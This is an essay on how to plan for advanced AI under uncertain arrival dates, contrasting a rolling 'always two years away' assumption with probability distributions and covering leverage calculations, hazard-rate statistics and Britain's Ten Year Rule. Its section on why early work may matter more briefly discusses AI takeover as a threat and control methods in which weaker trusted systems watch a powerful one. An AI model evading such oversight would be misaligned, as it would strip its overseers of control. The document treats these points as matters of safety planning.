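# Planning for advanced AI: assuming it is always close, or using a probability distribution

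## Two ways to plan for an event with no known date

Planning for advanced AI means deciding today what governments, companies, researchers and funders should do about AI systems capable enough to change civilisation. The plans cover safety research, regulation, security at AI companies, training specialists and helping people whose jobs disappear. This work can take anywhere from weeks to a decade, so every planner has to assume something about when such systems will arrive. Nobody knows when that will be. Published forecasts range from 2027 into the next century, and individual forecasters have moved their dates by decades.

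People plan for an event with no known date in two broad ways. Under a rolling short-horizon assumption, they plan as if the event were always a fixed short time away, such as two years, and renew the assumption if that time passes without the event. Under a forecast distribution, they spread probability over many possible dates, including the chance that the event comes very late or never, and revise it as evidence comes in. In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People use the word for both a single year and a whole distribution, which causes a lot of confusion.

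### The same decision every January

A hypothetical foundation official can fund one project a year to protect the public from AI accidents. She can update the emergency instructions at hospitals and power companies, which protects people for a year, or she can found a school for safety inspectors. The school has a lead time of five years, meaning that it gives no protection during those years but a great deal afterwards.

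In January 2026 she assumes that transformative AI (AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress) is two years away. The school would produce its first inspectors in 2031, three years too late, so she pays for the emergency instructions. In January 2027 transformative AI has not arrived. She again assumes it is two years away, and the school would again be three years too late. If it still has not arrived by 2036, she will have made the same choice eleven times, and inspectors from a school founded in 2026 would have been at work for five years. Each choice makes sense given her assumption, but because she renews the assumption every year, she never funds the school.

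A colleague with the same budget uses a distribution. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that the event won't happen before 2031, so he values the school at about half of what it would be worth if he were sure of having the time. If that is still more than the emergency instructions are worth, he founds the school. The following January, he updates the odds using the past year's evidence. If he then thinks the event will probably arrive within eighteen months, he sets the school aside and buys the emergency instructions, as she does.

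So a visitor who sees the foundation in a single January may be unable to tell the two planners apart. The visitor would have to ask what could make each planner change the date, and what happened to the last date each one used. This difference matters a good deal in late 2026, because some serious forecasters put much of their probability on 2027. They may be wrong, but they based their short forecast on evidence and would drop it if other evidence went against it, unlike a planner who assumes a short timeline and never revises it.

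### Reading a distribution

One example is Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution, from early 2026, for when AI might become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known people in the "short timelines" camp. The philosopher Toby Ord reports the distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026).

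Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would have come by then. His median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have come, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The mode falls before the median because the event cannot arrive in the past but can arrive arbitrarily late, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines over decades.

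Ord thinks a smart policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's probability distribution would reply that Kokotajlo has no idea when advanced AI will arrive. It could come anytime from next year to six presidential terms away, with a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside even that range. Ord admits that this summary understates the information in the distribution, but he prefers it to "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as "between 3 and 5".

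Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecast seem to have changed more than it did. After Kokotajlo and his colleagues updated their forecasts at the end of 2025, the Washington Post compared their old mode, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). That comparison suggests a delay of more than three years. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year.

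One more quantity matters to anyone who decides again every year. The hazard rate is the chance that the event comes in the next period, given that it has not come yet. Ord breaks Kokotajlo's distribution down by US presidential term, and the hazard rates follow by division:

| Period | Chance that the event comes then | Chance that it has not come before | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% | 100% | 28% |
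| Next term | 35% | 72% | 49% |
| The term after that | 13% | 37% | 35% |
| Later or never | 24% | 24% | – |

Someone who held this distribution and reached January 2029 without the event should worry more about the next four years than they did in 2026 about the years to 2029. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since less than three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote.) By 2033 the worry should ease somewhat. This assumes they learned nothing except that the event had not happened, which is never quite true. Within months, Kokotajlo's own forecast moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post he co-wrote, forecasts AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The early-2026 figures are therefore only an illustration, and nobody should plan on them.

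Broad distributions are common even among people who disagree about the median. Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

### Forecast, premise and message

People often fail to distinguish between forecasting that the event is near, planning as if it is near, and telling the public that it is near. Someone can do any one of these without the others.

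The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier date than the median forecasts behind it. It is a month-by-month story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and writing a story about the most likely year is not dishonest. But they also wanted readers. Lifland, interviewed on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), called scenarios a good medium for a wide audience because they feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Many outlets then reported the story as a precise prediction.

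Defence planners routinely plan for an early date without forecasting one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely. They want governments to treat the early arrival of advanced AI the same way. Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, although his own median estimate is twelve years away. Others prioritise early dates because they believe effort does more good if advanced AI arrives soon.

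People can argue for urgent action without predicting a near date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the decisive advance might take another ten years or might come tomorrow. It still calls for humanity to react soon, because nobody knows when the advance will come.

A planner can also expect an early arrival without relying on it entirely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

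If advanced AI does not arrive in 2027, that would count against a forecast in proportion to the probability the forecaster gave that year. It would be little reason to reject a decision to prepare, just as a year without a fire is little reason to reject insurance. For a public message, what listeners remember may matter more than what the forecaster wrote in the footnotes.

### Where the rolling assumption turns up

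Few people defend the rolling assumption in its pure form, but some follow it in practice. They repeatedly say the event is two or three years away, plan only for the next few years, or repeat warnings without keeping a record of earlier ones.

The best-known statements come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that AI could surpass humans "in almost everything" within two to three years, according to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), but he added that he did not know exactly when and that it could plausibly take longer. The same month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", and he set his argument for restricting US chip exports to China in those years. In February, Anthropic's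 statement on the Paris AI summit gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030. In March, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", intellectually at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027.

A year later, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. In another passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at nearly every task within "a few years" at most.

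Amodei's predicted dates mostly stayed fixed as time passed. Two to three years from January 2025 and one to two years from January 2026 both mean early 2027 to early 2028, so the event came a year closer after a year, as it should in an honest forecast. But in 2026 he introduced "1–2 years" as something he had already written in a 2024 essay, and if he meant that literally, the earliest date did move later. A larger problem is that outsiders can't tell how probable he thought any of this was. "Most likely" and "we expect" suggest more than half, while "possibly" and "could" suggest much less. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, gives about 50% as a guess at what the company meant and 6% as its author's own estimate.

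The forecast window is still open in December 2026, so sceptics should be careful about drawing conclusions from it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had underestimated it. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

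Strategies that count only the next few years are harder to document, because people seldom write down the options they dismissed. Ord says he hesitated to begin *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought advanced AI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time to write another. He now believes he gave this argument too much weight. This is one man's recollection, and he had reasons for his worry at the time, but it follows the same pattern as the foundation official's case, with the same premise counting against the same kind of project twice, years apart.

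The AI Futures Project keeps a record of how forecasts have changed. By its reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 at the end of 2022. It stayed at 2027 until January 2025, then moved to December 2030 within a year. Anyone who started watching in 2025 would have seen the date move back by more than three years in a single year, and might have called it a rolling horizon. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported a move the other way. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of software task that AI could complete was doubling faster than he had thought, and Lifland's forecast shifted by a similar amount. A rolling date only moves later, by exactly the time that has passed,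 whereas Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions by varying amounts, and he has given reasons for the changes. He has also checked his predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

### Blurred thresholds

This bookkeeping works only if people can tell whether the event has happened, and with AI they often cannot. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but people set the bar in different places. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the climb through it, and later they will agree that they have come out above it, but the haze thickens so gradually on the way up that nobody can name the step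 at which they entered. He thinks that AI is already in the haze. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems counted as AGI; Ord would set the bar a little higher. He uses "transformative AI" to try to define a threshold that matters for planning, but the rate of technological progress need not double in the same year that half of all people become permanently unemployable.

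The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than anything else does. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though a newspaper might call either milestone "human-level AI".

Because "AGI" is so loosely defined, its predicted date can keep moving back without anyone noticing. Suppose someone says that AGI is two years off. Two years later, systems are much better but still fail at some things. The speaker can use a weaker definition and say that AGI has arrived, or use a stronger one and say that it is another two years off. Either way, nobody can prove the original prediction wrong. Sceptics can also raise the standard each time a system meets it, so that AGI always remains in the future. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025)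 argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the industry profits from this, because promises about an undefined technology in an undefined future are almost impossible to check and so keep attracting money and attention. This criticism applies much more to loose talk of AGI than to forecasts that give probabilities for a named milestone.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed, so a person who has said "timelines are short" for years has used the phrase for very different dates. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the change in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so preparation should start at once. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. Now 10 or 20 years counts as a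 long timeline. According to Ord, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 in five years. That is about nine times as fast as the passage of time alone would explain, whereas under a rolling forecast the wait would have stayed the same.

The remedy is to write down the event, the date and the probability in advance, which is tedious. Redwood Research tried to do this on Anthropic's behalf. It took "powerful AI" to mean systems that can automate virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI systems clearly cannot do this by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have failed, and Redwood asks the people who made it to say so.

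## The case for assuming advanced AI is close

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticized Ord's case for a broad distribution in a long comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted that a planner's distribution should be broad, but he thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway.

Part of his reason was his own forecast. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He was not assuming a near date, since he also saw a 50% chance that it would take longer than five years. His other reason was that he thinks the same work does more good if AI arrives soon. This reason matters more for planners, because it could hold even if a near date were unlikely.

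### Why work might count for more if AI comes early

If AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, it will do so in a world much like today's. In Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor expect that governments and most industries outside software would still make little use of AI, the US government would not have invested heavily in safety research, and no binding international agreement would cover the technology. Few people would have had time to start preparing for advanced AI, so each person's work would matter more. If AI takes longer, many more people will probably work on this, including world leaders, and existing work will have had time to produce results.

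Greenblatt also thinks advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, and that most work does more good where the danger is greater. MacAskill and Taylor agree about the danger, because they expect AI to improve faster if it comes early. The most practical ways to keep a powerful AI system under control use weaker, trusted systems to watch and train it, and these methods work less well if AI improves very fast. Their one reservation is that today's systems may be unusually safe, because they absorb a good deal about human values from human writing. Advanced AI would probably be built on these systems if it arrived early, but might not be if it arrived later.

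Extra effort changes the outcome most when success and failure are both realistic possibilities, and very little when either is nearly certain, so work on a more dangerous scenario does not always do more good. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), shows that two people with the same timeline can therefore reasonably focus on different arrival dates, depending on how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely overall may find most of the risk in unusually early arrivals, and should work on those. If they think it is very likely, they may instead conclude that humanity survives mainly if AI takes a long time, and should work on late arrivals, where effort could still prevent catastrophe.

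Plans for an early date can also be better targeted, because planners know which companies and countries are likely to build the technology, roughly how they will build it, and which politicians will be in office. For 2040, they have to guess at all of this. Delaney mentions a political exception, which is that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety rules may see better prospects under a later government.

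Assuming a near date also makes it harder to put off preparing. Ord, interviewed in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will take it as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. Wiblin added that even officials who do expect AI soon seem to change almost nothing. Greenblatt expects that assuming a near date also helps people think in concrete, practical terms. Anyone who has worked to a deadline will find this plausible, but he gives no evidence.

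The last argument is that preparing for early AI also helps if AI comes late. Greenblatt expects work aimed at an early date to remain fairly useful in that case, and generally to do little harm, whereas work aimed at a late date tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Delaney similarly argues that a planner who prepares for 2028 can make a new plan if AI doesn't arrive until 2040, but one who prepares for 2040 can't do the same if AI arrives in 2028.

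This is true of people and skills more than of plans. MacAskill and Taylor expect researchers who come together for urgent work to be able to move on to other problems later. But the claim that early plans are easy to target is in tension with the claim that they transfer. The more closely a plan fits today's companies and officials, the less of it is likely to be useful in 2035, when other companies may lead and other people will be in office. Some work also can't wait, such as Delaney's example of building a community, which takes years of sequential steps and can't be rushed at the end.

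Some short-horizon choices are also hard to undo. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord worried about companies that sacrifice their principles to please whoever is in power, and about safety advocates who do the same to please whichever company is ahead. They might at least gain some influence at the right moment if AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2038, they will have spent ten years living with the compromise.

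### Probability times leverage

All these arguments feed into one multiplication:

**priority of a date = probability that AI arrives then × leverage at that date**

Leverage is how much good an effort does if advanced AI arrives on a given date. It doesn't depend on how likely that date is, so a planner has to estimate the two separately.

Suppose a grant-maker thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early and an 80% chance that it arrives late. She estimates the risk of catastrophe at 40% in the early case and 5% in the late case, and thinks her money can remove a tenth of the risk in either. Her money would then cut the risk by 4 percentage points if AI comes early and by half a point if it comes late, so her leverage is eight times as high in the early case. Weighted by probability, the reductions are 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, so the early case gets two thirds of the priority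 even though it is less likely.

An early date with probability *p* gets more than half of the priority if its leverage is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times that of the late date. If the early date has a 20% chance, its leverage must be more than four times that of the late date.

| Probability of early arrival | Leverage ratio at which it gets half of the priority | Ratio at which it gets two thirds |
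|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 38 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

People with the shortest forecasts made in late 2026 therefore hardly need the leverage argument. Someone who sees a 40% chance of advanced AI in 2027 should put half their effort into preparing for that case even if early work is only 1.5 times as useful as later work. Someone who sees a 5% chance would have to believe early work is 19 times as useful, which is a much bolder claim.

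To turn priorities into shares of effort, a planner also has to assume how quickly the benefit of extra work declines. Dividing effort in proportion to priority is best if each doubling of the effort on a date adds the same amount of good. The thousandth researcher usually helps less than the first, so a sensible planner spreads effort across dates. If every researcher helped equally, the planner should put everything on the date with the highest priority, even if it led by only a little.

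*Timelines to what?* (2026), an article in the newsletter Multiplier, works through an example with four periods. It starts by weighting each period by the importance of the decisions people will make in it, rather than by the probability that AI arrives then, because many important decisions will come before or after the arrival. Greenblatt endorsed roughly these weights in conversation with the writer, who then multiplied them by rough guesses at leverage.

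| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The writer's example is a student deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that. Without the leverage weights, the student gives up 15% of the total importance and gains 40% of the next 45%, which is 18%, so the degree is worth taking. With the weights, the student gives up 44% and gains about 17%, so they should go straight to work.

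So the decision depends on the leverage figures, which are very uncertain. The writer adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may be totally wrong. If leverage were 1.5 instead of 3 before 2029, and 1 instead of a third after 2036, the share for the years before 2029 would fall from 44% to 21%, and the degree would look about as good as going straight to work.

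### What success is worth at each date

MacAskill and Taylor think a person's leverage depends both on how much risk the person can remove and on how good the future would then be. Discussions of leverage usually cover only the first. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is only as valuable as the future that follows, so it achieves less if that future is likely to go badly for some other reason.

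They therefore separate two ways to do good. The value of work against takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. The value of work to improve that future, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI, is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. A planner working on one problem has to consider how well other people will deal with the other.

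MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- **2027.** One of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. AI then improves quickly, which makes it easier for one company or government to gain overwhelming power.
- **2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, and new companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. Society has had most of a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.
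- **2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. People who work on AI safety have had almost twenty more years to learn and to build up resources, but they may have little influence over whoever is in charge.

To estimate what a future without takeover would be worth, each author guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. The product is a rough estimate of the chance that the future turns out close to the best possible. "Extreme concentration of power" means fewer than twenty people control nearly all of the world's resources.

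| Chance of… | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| those people then thinking and bargaining well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
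| **All four** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.044** | **0.068** |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, but a planner choosing between dates needs only the ratio between them. By Taylor's figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027. By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. Waiting still longer does not help, because both expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. They value success in 2035 at 93% and 58% more than success in 2045. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, so 93% should be nearer 75%.)

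These estimates make early work harder to justify, but not impossible. A planner who gives 2027 a 20% chance and, for simplicity, gives 2035 the other 80% needs four times as much leverage in 2027 to justify spending half the effort on that scenario. If success is worth 29% to 54% more in 2035, the work has to remove five to six times as much takeover risk in 2027 as it would in 2035. For a planner who gives 2027 a 40% chance, about twice as much is enough.

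The best dates to plan for depend on what people have to offer. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would probably do the most to prevent AI takeover if advanced AI arrives within a few years. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because new organisations would need to hire and train staff. With more time, they could increase spending gradually, and might eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future after takeover has been avoided, they tentatively suggest still later dates, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided takeover by then.

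More time also lets resources grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for eight years, the community would have between two and six times its present resources. But governments would also have more time to act, which would leave less for the community to do.

The authors warn against relying on the numbers. With a slightly different model, or on another day, they could easily have found that success is worth most if AI comes early. Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the last two rows of the table, which cover people's values and how well they think and bargain. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last row. Their method is more persuasive than their result. Anyone who claims that early work has more leverage should say how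 much success would be worth, as well as how much risk the work would remove.

In his comment, Greenblatt said the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that much of the work should go into improving the future, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He disagreed with both parts but said he was very uncertain.

### Hedging and betting

Ord accepts much of the case for early work. In the interview with Wiblin, he agreed that it is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. He thinks governments give early arrival far too little weight, and considers this a bigger mistake than the overconfidence about short timelines that he sees among some friends and colleagues.

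Ord's example is a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. If it comes within a year, the town has no time to build banks of earth to divert the lava, so it needs an evacuation plan now. But if the town prepares only for evacuation and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the banks. Ord wants the town to plan the evacuation and also start on the banks.

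Ord is less sure that AI safety specialists need to hear more about early dates. He recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against early arrival, but says that these specialists already hedge heavily and may even be betting on it. Unlike hedging, betting would leave them with little useful work under way if the early date passed without advanced AI. Ord can't tell whether they are hedging or betting, because nobody knows how their work as a whole divides between early and late dates.

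*Timelines to what?* offers one reason for caution about this charge. Its weights give 44% of the effort to the years before 2029, almost three times those years' share of the important decisions, but still leave more than half for later years. The writer suspects that the AI safety field's actual division of effort may not be far from this. If the leverage figures are roughly right, specialists could be dividing their effort about as they should, but if the figures are wrong, Ord's worry is more serious.

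People also don't all need to plan for the same dates. Ord would have some people specialise in early dates and others in late ones, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. Delaney would have people who already work at leading AI companies or in important government jobs plan for very early dates, and secondary-school students plan for later ones, even if they all agreed on the probabilities, because a student can't do much if advanced AI arrives in 2027 but might be running a government office in 2045.

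### What would turn a weighting into a permanent assumption

Everything so far supports giving early dates extra weight. Delaney proposes a simple rule for doing so, planning for the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived instead of the median. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, that would have meant early 2029 instead of 2030. The rule produces a single near date, but it is not a rolling assumption, because the date changes with the distribution. Delaney offers the rule only as a simplification, and says that in principle planners should weigh the effects of their actions at every date.

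To justify planning every year as if AI were two years away, someone would also have to believe either that work aimed at early AI has enormous leverage or that extra effort keeps helping as much as the first effort did. If effort is divided in proportion to probability times usefulness, a 20% chance of early AI gets 95% of the effort only when work aimed at early AI is 76 times as useful as work aimed at later AI. Neither Greenblatt nor *Timelines to what?* claims anything close to that.

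The advantage would also have to last. Early work has high leverage partly because few people are doing it, and Greenblatt expects more people to join in if AI takes longer. If he is right, near-term work should become less neglected each year, and a planner who repeats the calculation annually should find a smaller advantage each time. The probability of AI arriving in the next two years would also have to stay high, even if it had not arrived in the last two.

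The planner would also need to be able to postpone all the work for late dates without losing anything, and MacAskill and Taylor say that people can't. Early work has to happen now, whereas if AI comes late there will be time to do the late work then. This is a good reason to do the early work first, once. But someone who makes the same argument every year never gets to the late work, like the foundation official who never funded the school.

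Greenblatt doesn't make that assumption in practice. In another comment on the forum, he argued that funders invest too little in building a community of people who care about humanity's long-term future, and suggested that programmes for university and school students might deserve more money too. Some of that work has quick results, since he thinks retreats make people more willing to act. But much of it would take years to have an effect, and someone who was certain that advanced AI would arrive within two years would have little reason to recruit school students.

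Another defence of always assuming advanced AI is close is psychological. A supporter could accept that, by the calculation, officials should plan for a mixture of dates, but argue that officials given a mixture will do nothing and will act only if given a near date. A calculation of leverage can't settle that claim, which is about how people respond to repeated deadlines.

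## What a horizon that never gets closer implies about probability

Someone who says every January that advanced AI is two years away is implicitly making a claim about probability. If they are right each time, the chance that advanced AI arrives within the next two years stays the same after each year without it. Radioactive decay follows this pattern. An atom that has survived for a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next year than it was at the start, yet physicists can say how long such atoms last on average.

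### Certainty about the rate

The atom's wait never shortens because its hazard rate is constant. If λ is that rate per year, and a "quiet" year is one in which the event doesn't come, then

**chance of *t* quiet years = e^(−λ*t*)**

where e is about 2.718. The average wait is 1/λ years. This is the exponential distribution.

Suppose *s* quiet years have passed. The chance of *t* more is the chance of *s* + *t* quiet years divided by the chance of *s*, or e^(−λ(*s*+*t*)) / e^(−λ*s*). The *s* cancels and leaves e^(−λ*t*), so the years already waited make no difference. Statisticians call this the memoryless property. A planner whose average wait stays at two years, however long they have waited, must be using the exponential distribution, because no other has that property.

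An average wait of two years means a rate of 0.5 a year, which gives the event a 39% chance of happening in any one year. The chance that it doesn't happen for five years is then 8%, and the chance that it doesn't happen for ten is 0.7%, or about 1 in 150. (If two years is the median wait rather than the average, the ten-year chance is 3%.) So anyone who has spent ten years assuming the event is two years away has seen an outcome that the assumption made very unlikely.

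That could be bad luck, but unless the planner was completely certain of the rate, she should also revise her estimate of it. Suppose she began 99% sure that the average wait was two years and 1% sure that it was twenty. Ten years without advanced AI are 90 times as likely if the average is twenty than if it is two, so by the end she should be only 52% sure that it is two. Physicists can be certain about the decay rates of atoms because they have watched enormous numbers of identical ones decay, but nobody has watched even one other civilisation build advanced AI.

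### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose a planner thinks advanced AI has either a 50% or a 5% chance of arriving each year, and finds the two equally believable. After each year without arrival, he multiplies his belief in the 50% rate by 0.5 and his belief in the 5% rate by 0.95, then rescales the two so they add up to 100%. After five such years the combined multipliers are 0.031 and 0.774, so his belief in the 50% rate is 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.774), or about 4%.

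| Quiet years so far | Belief in the 50% hazard | Chance of arrival next year | Further years until arrival is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% | 3 |
| 1 | 34% | 21% | 6 |
| 2 | 22% | 15% | 9 |
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 13 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5% | 14 |

The two possible hazards have not changed, but the wait lengthens from 3 years to 13 because the planner has learned which one he is probably facing.

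Most planners would consider many possible rates instead of two. A convenient way to describe their beliefs is the gamma distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*. Roughly speaking, the planner is as confident as if they had watched for *b* years and seen *a* events. They expect a rate of *a*/*b* at the start, and after *t* quiet years they expect

**rate = *a* / (*b* + *t*)**

Every quiet year makes the bottom of the fraction bigger and leaves the top alone, so the rate they expect always falls.

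With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the expected rate starts at 0.5 a year, the same as under the two-year assumption, and falls to 0.25 after two quiet years and 0.08 after ten. The chance of *t* quiet years is (*b* / (*b* + *t*))^*a*, so the chance of ten is 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 150 under the two-year assumption. The median wait starts at two years and grows by one year for each quiet year. This planner can honestly estimate two years in 2026, but her estimate should be twelve years by 2036 if advanced AI has not arrived and she has learned nothing else.

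Raising *a* and *b* in proportion keeps the starting rate at 0.5 but makes the planner revise it less after each quiet year. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 200, ten quiet years lower the rate only to 0.48. The rolling assumption is the limit as *a* and *b* go to infinity, where no number of quiet years changes the rate.

### Dates that slip and probabilities that drift

A forecaster's median date can move later every year even if she has made no mistake. Each year without the event removes the earliest part of her distribution, which moves the median later. How far it moves depends on how her hazard, the yearly chance of the event given that it hasn't happened yet, changes over time. If she is sure the event will come within ten years and thinks every date equally likely, her median is five years away at first and four years away after two years without the event. The median date has moved one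 year later, which is less than the time that has passed, because her hazard rises as the deadline approaches. With a constant hazard it would move by exactly the time that has passed, and with a falling hazard it would move by more.

The probability that the event comes by a fixed date is more constrained. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. The planner with two possible hazards starts with a 60% chance of arrival within five years. The event has a 27.5% chance of coming in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 72.5% chance of not coming that year, which would lower it to 44%. The weighted average is still 60%. If a forecaster expects to give 40% next year, on average, she should give 40% now.

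This rule is easy to misapply. Until the event happens, an observer sees only years without it, and in this example the probability falls in each of those years. A series of falls therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster is bad.

A reader can learn a lot from a few old forecasts by choosing one milestone and one calendar date, such as the end of 2030, then comparing the probability each forecast gave to arrival by that date and looking at why it changed. An honest forecaster's probability should fall somewhat as time passes without the milestone, fall further on evidence of slow progress, and rise on evidence of fast progress. If she was confident that the milestone would arrive in the last few years and it didn't, she should also become less confident that it will arrive in the next few.

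A planner who always expects the event to be two years away on average gives a 92% chance in January 2026 that it will come by January 2031. If it doesn't, he then gives a 92% chance that it will come by January 2036. His forecast should change after that failure unless he is certain of the event's rate. Readers can't compare probabilities in this way if a speaker has published only single dates. They can only check whether the speaker gave reasons and moved the dates both earlier and later, as Kokotajlo did.

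### Britain's Ten Year Rule

Governments can also assume that danger is always far away. In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed forces to plan as if the empire would fight no great war for ten years. International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* records a fall in military spending from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22, though much of that fall must have been due to the end of the First World War. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, made the rule renew itself, so the ten years always began from the present. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected without success that nobody could ever rule out war within the next ten years.

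The 1919 version had an end date and turned out to be right, since Britain fought no great war before August 1929. The self-renewing version always set the chance of a great war in the next ten years at zero. That is less coherent than "always two years away", because an assumption that the chance is always zero can't stay true of any event that eventually happens.

Britain went to war in September 1939, so the ten-year assumption stopped being correct in September 1929. Ministers had no way to notice the change from the rule itself. They dropped it in March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai and the heads of the armed forces had protested again about their shortages.

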